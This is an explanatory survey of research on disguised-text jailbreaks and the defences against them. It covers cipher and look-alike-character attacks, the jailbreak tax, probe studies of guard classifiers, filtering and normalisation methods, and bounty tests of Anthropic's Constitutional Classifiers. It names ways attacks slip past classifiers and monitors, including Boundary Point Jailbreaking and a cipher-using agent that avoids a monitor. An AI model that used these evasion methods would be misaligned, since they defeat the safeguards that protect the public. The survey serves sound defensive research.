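Researchers usually put a disguised request inside a template, such as an introduction stating that the text is encoded and by what method. A model might be reacting to the introduction instead of the disguised characters.

The control for this is to keep the template and leave the request in ordinary letters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports the harm gap for all three versions, from a separate run whose figures differ slightly from those above:

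| Model | Plain request | Template, plain text | Template, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The template alone closed most of Llama's gap by raising its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the look-alike characters caused the narrowing. The template widened Mistral's gap because the model refused more harmful requests, and the characters then narrowed it again. Mistral's figures are less reliable because many of its answers in this test just repeated the request.

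In the 2023 cipher experiments, the surrounding prompt instead made GPT-4 much more willing to answer, so a template can evidently either increase or decrease a model's willingness.

### What further training repaired

Tülu 3's developers have published the model at three successive stages of its training, all built on the same base model. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third is reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The same test on each stage gave these results:

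| After stage | Gap, plain | Gap, look-alikes | Difference | Harmful look-alikes refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 99% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 94% | 48% |

The later stages helped with disguised text. The gap for look-alikes rose by 0.26, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. But the gap for plain text rose by almost the same amount, so look-alikes remained about as far behind plain text as before.

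A test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement, because refusals of those requests fell from 99% to 94%. That difference of five requests could be chance and, if anything, looks like a decline. The result comes from one training recipe on one small model, and other recipes might close the gap, especially if they included disguised examples.

### The jailbreak tax

Even when the judge correctly finds that the model answered, the answer may be worse than the one the model would have given without the jailbreak.

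Souly and colleagues found early evidence of this in two experiments with 37 jailbreaks. They applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests given to Dolphin, a model without refusal training, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. Neither setup called for a refusal, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality the most.

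Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and a way to measure it exactly. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, but easy to check arithmetic. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. In another version, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs, which set off a model's existing refusals without changing the sums. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

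$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model agreed to answer. If a model normally gets 80% right but gets 60% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the model lost a quarter of its normal accuracy.

The tax varied widely, even among jailbreaks that overcame refusals about equally often. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant AI reduced accuracy very little. PAIR and TAP, which have one model rewrite the prompt for another, reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. StrongREJECT had rated PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks. Rewriting may damage mathematics problems more than the requests in StrongREJECT, but a grader who looks for specific and convincing answers may also give high marks to some that are wrong.

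### Better readers pay less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, tested whether jailbreaks still make newer models less capable. It used 28 jailbreaks, including 19 ciphers, many of which came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

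Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under jailbreaks. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak and its average percentage with one. The second column shows how many percentage points models gain without a jailbreak when they are allowed to reason before answering.

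| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge) | 1 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| ProtocolQA (lab procedures) | 7 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 7 | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 25 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

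Almost two-thirds of Opus's loss comes from one test, CloningScenarios. The average loss on the other four is about 3.5%. The questions in CloningScenarios are long, and the typical jailbreak adds nearly 16,000 tokens to each, several times more than on any other test. Even on this test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did almost as well as the previous Opus without a jailbreak.

The improvement seems to come mainly from stronger models' better decoding. A model has to decode a question in cipher before it can answer it, and a decoding mistake ruins the answer however much the model knows. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (*r* = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Once a model decodes the question accurately, it can answer much as it would in plain text. This adds to the danger of mismatched generalization,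 because a stronger model can read more disguised questions and answer them better.

Accuracy still falls more on reasoning tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where recalling a fact is usually enough. The researchers suggest that keeping track of a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate across steps. They didn't test this explanation, and the pattern itself isn't established, because there were only five tests and they also differ in subject and length. Haiku doesn't fit the pattern, presumably because it often fails before it has a question to reason about.

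In a preliminary experiment with longer tasks, the loss was much bigger. A variant of Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent, searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself, and its scores fell by an average of 40% under nine jailbreaks. The researchers wanted the agent to stay in cipher throughout, because a monitor would notice plain text, but it often went back to ordinary language. The jailbreak tax is therefore still large for this kind of work, though a better-designed attack might reduce it.

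### Why safety cases shouldn't count on it

The Anthropic researchers advise developers not to include the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. A developer who included it would be arguing that anyone who jailbroke the model would get only a muddled version of its knowledge.

The falling average is one reason, but attackers can also choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy least. Most of the 28 fail against Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguard classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models. One complex cipher often succeeded but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That loss would be a real protection if attackers had no other way through, but in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a program searches for text to place before the question. The question itself stays readable, so the model has nothing to decode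 and can largely ignore the added text. This attack got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

The study covers only Claude models, and it assumes that performance drops as much on harmful requests as on harmless biology questions. The multiple-choice format may also understate the drop, because a model that couldn't decode the question could still guess, and the answer options were often in plain text. Neither helps a model that has to write a full set of instructions. Still, the result is somewhat more credible because it is unwelcome for a company that sells these models.

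### Two studies of the same small models

The seven-model study by Niloy and Rahaman reports that obfuscated requests succeeded 62.3% of the time. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that small models refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike characters. Three models appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain the contradiction.

A reported success rate depends largely on what counts as a success. Niloy and Rahaman counted partial answers as well as fully harmful ones. They don't break down the fully harmful answers by both model and type of attack, but their totals set an upper limit for each combination. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave only one fully harmful answer in the whole study, so at most one of its 50 answers to obfuscated requests (2%) was fully harmful.

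| Model | Obfuscated: harmful or partial | Obfuscated: fully harmful, at most | Look-alikes: not refused | Bold letters: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 2% | 1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 44% | 9% | Couldn't read them |

By the strict standard, the two studies are compatible for Llama and Qwen. For Mistral the limit is too loose to settle anything.

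The studies also used different encodings. Niloy and Rahaman used no look-alike characters. In the other study, none of the models could read Base64, which further suggests that most of the partial successes came from milder disguises. The last column shows how much the choice of encoding matters. When only the style of letter changed, Llama went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering 41% of them.

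The effect of the templates is harder to judge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used a template that announced the encoding, and the announcement alone raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 37% to 60%. Niloy and Rahaman don't describe the wording around their encoded text. If they used no announcement, or a friendlier one, the models they tested may have refused less often.

Mistral's results are still hard to explain. In one study, disguising harmful requests raised the success rate of attacks on it from 46% to 72%. In the other, disguising them lowered the share it didn't refuse from 62% to 9%. Stricter scoring might shrink the increase in the first study but wouldn't obviously reverse it, so differences in the encodings or templates probably explain the opposite results. Nobody has sent the same requests in both studies' encodings, with and without a template, and had people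 score the answers.

It is also unclear whether the partial answers contained usable information. At least 29 of Llama's 50 answers to obfuscated requests were partial, and the judge that rated them has still not been validated. If the partial answers were usable, small models are easy to jailbreak with mild disguises. If they were mostly vague or garbled, the 62.3% figure overstates how well the jailbreak worked, as happened with Scots Gaelic.

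## Why safeguard classifiers miss encoded text, and tests of repairs

A safeguard classifier can let an encoded request through for two reasons. It may fail to recover the harmful meaning, which Zhang and colleagues call a capability failure, or it may recover the meaning and still answer "safe", which they call a policy failure. Counting the attacks that get through can't distinguish these cases, so they examined the internals of two open-weight classifiers.

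### What the two classifiers blocked

The classifiers were Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and WildGuard, with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues gave both of them 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in 19 encodings. A short line before each encoded request named the encoding. The table shows how many requests out of 100 each classifier blocked:

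| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike characters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |

Both classifiers still caught most harmful requests in these two disguises. But across the twelve standard codes and ciphers, which included Base64, Morse code and letter shifts, WildGuard blocked no harmful requests and Llama Guard blocked only two, both among the 100 written in ROT13. With full-width letters, which are wide versions of the Latin alphabet designed for use beside Chinese and Japanese characters, Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none.

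### Looking for the meaning inside

As a classifier processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property from such a list:

$$\text{score} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n$$

The *x* values come from the classifier. A fitting procedure sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

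Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on plain-text prompts and then applied it, unchanged, to the encoded ones. If the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the classifier has presumably recovered something close to their plain meaning. A probe fitted on encoded prompts would be weaker evidence, because it could pick up any difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, even if the classifier had decoded nothing.

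They measured the separation as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For individual prompts, they counted a harmful request as recovered if it scored higher than three-quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding.

### Controls for length and memorised items

An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on most of the encodings. Stricter checks removed most of them:

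| Check added | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Allow for prompt length | 6 | 7 |
| Compare with unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Fit and test on different requests | 3 | 4 |

The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Longer requests stay longer in every encoding, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting length alone. The second row shows how well the probe did when the test controlled for length.

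The next check used encodings that the classifiers almost certainly can't read. A classifier only gives verdicts, so the researchers asked the general-purpose models underlying the two classifiers to decode the text. One model failed completely on 12 encodings and the other on 14. Any success of the probe on those encodings had to be spurious, so its scores there set a minimum that a real result should exceed. In the first analysis, Llama Guard had appeared to recover 77 of 100 harmful requests in a letter-shift cipher and let all of them through. This was the largest effect in the study, but it disappeared because the underlying model couldn't decode the cipher at all.

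The probe might also have scored well by memorising which requests were harmful, since it was fitted on plain-text versions of the same requests it was tested on. The researchers therefore fitted it on half of the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The best separation fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

A separate check tested the line that names the encoding. For one encoding, which adds accent-like marks to letters, WildGuard blocked 44 harmless plain-text requests that followed this line, but only 25 harmful requests written in the encoding. Zhang and colleagues discarded this case too.

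### What survived

Three encodings remained for each classifier: look-alike characters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Reversed word order served only as a control because it leaves every word readable. The policy failure was clear only for invisible characters, where on average 8 of 100 harmful requests to Llama Guard and 7 of 100 to WildGuard counted as recovered but not blocked. In most of the random splits, the number was between 2 and 16 for Llama Guard and between 2 and 14 for WildGuard. Without the check for memorised items, the figures would have been 17 for Llama Guard and 23 for WildGuard.

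Even these numbers may be too high, because the cut-off counts a quarter of harmless requests as "recovered" by design. Llama Guard let through 17 harmful requests with invisible characters, and WildGuard let through 29. If the classifiers had recovered nothing from those requests, the probe would still label about 4 of Llama Guard's and 7 of WildGuard's as recovered. The actual counts were 8 and 7, so only Llama Guard's is above that level. WildGuard does seem to recover the meaning of many such requests, though perhaps mainly the ones it blocks. Zhang and colleagues instead treat both figures as lower bounds, because a probe tested on unfamiliar requests tends to miss some real cases.

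The probe found no reliable signal for true ciphers. The researchers report these cases as unmeasured because the meaning might have been present in a form that a linear formula can't detect, or in a part of the classifier they didn't examine. A capability failure is the more likely explanation, since the underlying models couldn't decode most of the ciphers either.

The study also can't show that a classifier could have used the meaning the probe found. Zhang and colleagues plan to test this next by removing that information from the classifier's activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

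### Why the remedies differ

If a classifier can't recover the meaning of encoded text, training it on more examples of which requests to block won't help, because its internal activations lack the information needed to judge the request. It needs a separate decoder or training to read the encoding. If it already recovers the meaning, a decoder adds little, and the obvious remedy is more training on which requests to block.

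Training on disguised text also has drawbacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard trained partly on such text and tested in Russian. The guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of plain harmless requests but 13.9% of disguised ones. As the developers added more training data, the guard repeatedly flagged fewer harmless disguised requests but missed more harmful ones, or the reverse.

The guard also had trouble with small changes to a disguise from its training data. One test used harmful requests typed as if on the wrong keyboard layout, and the test version of this disguise differed from the training version in only a few characters. An early build missed 67.5% of these requests, probably because it had learned particular substitutions rather than how to undo the disguise in general.

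### Normalising characters

Before text reaches the classifier, software can restore its ordinary spelling by deleting invisible characters and replacing each look-alike character with the letter it imitates.

NFKC, the usual procedure for standardizing characters, isn't enough. It converts variants such as full-width letters to ordinary ones, but a Cyrillic "о" is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that NFKC had no effect on look-alikes from other alphabets, so the researchers added a separate replacement table for them.

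Some of the best evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, which can be attacked with the same obfuscation. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. Normalisation exactly restored 97% of documents with invisible characters and cut that rate to 1.0%.

That study also compared a list of 47 hand-picked look-alike pairs with the full list published by the Unicode Consortium. The short list worked better, even though it undid only 61.8% of the substitutions and the full list undid 98.0%. On one set of undisguised documents, the full list altered 15% of the texts and the short list 3%. The full list also increased false positives for four of nine detectors, and the short list for none.

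*Baszta* (2026) tests normalisation on a Polish safety classifier, using 520 prompts and six disguises. The disguises changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions, and normalisation reduced this to 3.0%. For look-alike characters, it reduced the changes to zero. But the developers had applied the disguises themselves, so they knew exactly what to reverse.

Normalisation can't help with ciphers, and it can damage legitimate text. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would also alter ordinary Russian sentences, and stripping invisible characters would remove one that correct Persian spelling uses. A developer can limit the damage by normalising only the classifier's copy of the prompt, though the classifier might then misjudge the altered text.

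### Decoding before classifying

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that wanted to protect customer-service chatbots without sending messages to outside firms.

The decoder first checks whether the prompt is Base64 and, if so, decodes it. If not, a language detector checks for Zulu, and a translation program turns any Zulu prompt into English. If the prompt is neither Base64 nor Zulu, the decoder tries every possible letter shift until the result looks like English. It then passes the recovered text to Llama Guard, which has about 4 million extra parameters trained to recognise jailbreaks.

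The researchers started with 1,879 harmful requests and put each one through ten kinds of attack, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Three kinds were disguises and the rest used prompt templates or computer code. They set aside 80% of the prompts for testing. The table gives the share of prompts that each system blocked:

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
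| Letter shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten kinds | 57.65% | 94.05% |

Most of the overall gain came from the extra training. The system blocked 92.31% of all attacks with the extra training but no decoder, compared with 76.23% with the decoder but no extra training. Adding the decoder to a trained guard raised the block rate by less than two percentage points.

The 92.31% is surprisingly high for a guard that can't decode. Disguised prompts made up 30% of the test, so this version must have blocked at least 74% of them, even if it blocked every other attack. It may have learned to read them, or it may have learned to treat anything resembling Base64 as an attack, since all of its extra training examples were labeled "unsafe".

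A test with harmless encoded prompts could distinguish these explanations, but the false-alarm test used only plain English. DecipherGuard flagged 1.12% of 2,000 ordinary prompts, up from 0.13% for Llama Guard alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language text might trigger the decoder. They also didn't test attack types missing from the training data. A letter shift is easy to reverse because there are only 25 possible shifts, but the decoder has no method for other substitution ciphers.

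*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) uses the model that the guard protects as the decoder, instead of a fixed list of decoders. The model transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain language, and the guard classifies the restatement. If the guard approves it, the model answers the original prompt. The decoder can read whatever the model can read and has as much computing time, so the theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to it.

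This method adds work to every conversation, and its safety depends on an accurate restatement. If the model leaves something out, the guard approves a different text from the one the model answers. Requests written as computer code also got past the guard in every form it read, so decoding can't fix this problem.

A service can also check the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xin and colleagues in which filtering both prompts and answers caught nearly every jailbreak tested.

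### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan try to detect encoded text without decoding it. Their filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. The result is lower for enciphered text, which splits into more tokens. For the 613 characters of King's speech, the calculation is:

$$\text{plain: } \frac{613}{128} \approx 4.8 \qquad\qquad \text{enciphered: } \frac{613}{294} \approx 2.1$$

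With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text that scores below 2.92, so it passes the plain speech and catches the enciphered one. Running it adds almost no computation, because the model has to split the text into tokens anyway.

The test used about 20,000 English prompts and versions of them in Base64, binary code, leetspeak, reversed text and a letter shift, about 120,000 texts in total. The filter distinguished plain from disguised text with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the disguise and the tokenizer. It worked even on texts of about three tokens. It can check a prompt a few tokens at a time to find a disguised passage in otherwise normal text.

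For each tokenizer, accuracy was the same for four of the five disguises, which suggests that nearly all the errors were plain prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. If so, it flagged roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of plain prompts. The plain prompts were all in English, and none of the seven collections they came from was specifically about programming, so the false-positive rate for people who work with code could be much higher.

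The filter also did much worse at telling disguised text from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, because a tokenizer may use many tokens for those scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. It usually splits a Chinese character into several pieces, so the pieces add up to more characters than the original text. For instance, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens. This excess shows that the text is in another script and not an English cipher. Zychlinski and Kainan do not address disguised text in those scripts, because they found no firm evidence that such attacks work.

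The filter doesn't detect whether a prompt is harmful, so a service that blocks every flagged prompt will also block harmless Base64 pasted in by programmers. Decoding flagged prompts and inspecting them more closely would be less disruptive, though slower.

### Filters for improbable text

Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, can work well against unreadable strings like those from GCG. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught every prompt GCG generated. The filter can also check a prompt in short segments, so that a long normal passage doesn't hide a strange ending.

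A filter that catches attacks made of random tokens can miss fluent ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, tested a filter against three automated attacks on early Gemini 1.5 models. The attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but they shared the same goal, so the comparison is useful. One attack added random tokens, and the other two used language models to write ordinary sentences. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the random-token attacks on one Gemini model and 68.75% on the other, but none of the fluent attacks.

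Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The attacks were at least as probable as ordinary text, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also block most harmless prompts. They report no detections in 3,000 records, but those records repeat the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. The filter clearly failed, but the evidence comes from only 100 distinct prompts.

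The same audit tested SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, and goes by the majority of the outcomes. It relies on machine-written gibberish no longer working after small changes. In earlier tests, SmoothLLM had reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. In the audit, fluent prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without the defence and 15.2% with it. On Microsoft's Phi-4, successes rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the character noise weakened the model's refusals. The increase could also be partly due to chance, since they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

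Perplexity filters can also flag honest users' prompts. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity. Yang and colleagues used a filter whose threshold was meant to flag at most 1% of safe prompts, but in their test it flagged 26.75% of safe prompts and 28.67% of jailbreaks, so it hardly distinguished the two.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a popular service. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and 100 of them are attacks with strange strings. A filter that catches 75% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would stop 75 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate prompts. If those legitimate prompts come mostly from programmers or people who write in less common scripts, nearly all of the burden falls on those users.

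### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Nearly all the success figures for the repairs above come from fixed attacks, so they measure how well each repair handles the disguises its developers expected. These figures are best read as upper limits on the protection against someone who studies the defence.

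This matters less for look-alike and invisible characters, because a good table also undoes new combinations of the characters it covers. It matters more for DecipherGuard's 94%, because the guard had trained on examples of all ten attack types. For perplexity filters, the problem is already visible in the fixed tests, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out that a search program can also optimize for low perplexity.

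Developers can build adaptation into training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and into testing, as Anthropic did when it invited people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers.

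## Organised attacks on deployed safeguards

Paying people to attack a safeguard is the most direct way to learn how well it withstands attackers who adapt. A bug bounty rewards outsiders who succeed. In expert red teaming, a few specialists do similar work with more time and often with inside information.

Most of the experiments described so far tried a fixed list of disguises on a model by itself. Paid attackers choose their own methods, including ones that no researcher has written about, and keep changing them until something works. They also attack the whole system or a close copy of it, including the software that connects the model to its classifiers. In a bounty that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one report looked like a complete break but depended on an ordinary bug in the system. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the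 bug, which let the system keep showing up to 128 tokens of an answer after a classifier flagged it.

### What a failed attack proves

A bounty that finds nothing is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Suppose that attackers make *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that they all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100,000 failures, one could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 further attempts of the same kind would succeed.

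The calculation covers only the kinds of attack that participants tried in the 100,000 attempts, and the next attacker may use a different kind. A bounty can also miss jailbreaks because participants stop when the reward no longer justifies the hours, and someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it rather than report it.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice who wants to build such a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and can't tell good answers from bad ones. A universal jailbreak is therefore much more dangerous in a novice's hands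 than a trick that works only once.

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turn the list into training data as follows:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
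2. Software and language models translate, reword and disguise these examples, sometimes in several ways at once.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add a large stock of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.

They then fine-tune two language models on the result, one to classify prompts and one to classify answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can cut it off partway. The prompt classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because an answer in a private code could get past the answer classifier, which receives only the answer.

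Disguising the training examples addresses mismatched generalization directly, since the classifiers learn from encoded text as well as plain text. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of disguise, more data and larger models generally improved the classifiers. Larger prompt classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, which fits the argument that a safeguard should keep pace with the model it protects.

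### The invited bounty

Before publication, Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively participated. The participants knew how the system was built. They tried role-play, gradual escalation, encodings, text inside images and prompts that other language models had helped to write. The researchers used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they describe it cautiously as more than 3,000 hours.

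None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six by this stricter standard across all their reports.

The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that matched the scoring guide because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores imply. They stand to benefit from that conclusion, but graders in other studies have overrated answers in a similar way.

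A more serious problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and it makes the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks less impressive, since much of what it blocked was ordinary use.

The researchers therefore trained a less restrictive version that covered only chemical weapons. On a set of jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. However, the jailbreak attempts were a fixed set, and nobody was adapting them to beat this version.

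Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the prototype's protection might be worth. They imagine a weapons project as a series of steps and suppose, based on their most successful participant, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each one. The chance of detailed help with all of ten steps is then

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

The researchers offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the next. That would not hold for someone with a universal jailbreak, who would probably get help with every step.

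### The public trial

Anthropic later tested a version of the classifiers in a seven-day public trial. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the trial and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four people got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one of them used a fully universal jailbreak. The others presumably needed different methods for different questions.

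The trial found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of work, which makes the defence strong against a lone attacker. However, it also showed that a crowd can do that much work in a week. If the person who succeeds publishes the method, everyone else can use it without repeating the work.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two types of attack. One spread a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text so that the prompt classifier didn't recognise it. The other made the model disguise its answer, sometimes in a way that could only be understood by reading the prompt, which the answer classifier had no access to.

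These attacks made the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then evaluates each part of the answer in that context. This makes disguises that depend on the prompt much easier to detect. Fragments of a request also tend to become recognisable once the model starts to combine them. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers.

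### A cheap first stage

Almost all traffic is harmless, so having a large classifier read everything wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next built a system with two stages. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which decided whether to block. The system could tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier, because an alarm led only to a closer look. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this design cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

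The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, the kind of simple formula that Zhang and colleagues used to study what guards recover from encoded text. Here the probe reads the internal activity of the protected model itself while it writes. The model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, it needs about

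$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe is also a practical version of the defence that the theorem about fast filters does not rule out, because the probe can use whatever the model has already decoded.

The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but it has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

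On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, almost as low as against a classifier that needs much more compute, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked best because they tend to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers often fail on the same attacks. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the verdict is based on a nearly equally weighted average of their scores.

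### The discovery rates

Anthropic ran a bounty on each design. A serious weakness here is what Cunningham and colleagues call a high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The fourth column gives the number of serious weaknesses expected if attackers had found them at the same rate as in the oldest design.

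| Design | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Expected at the oldest design's rate | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

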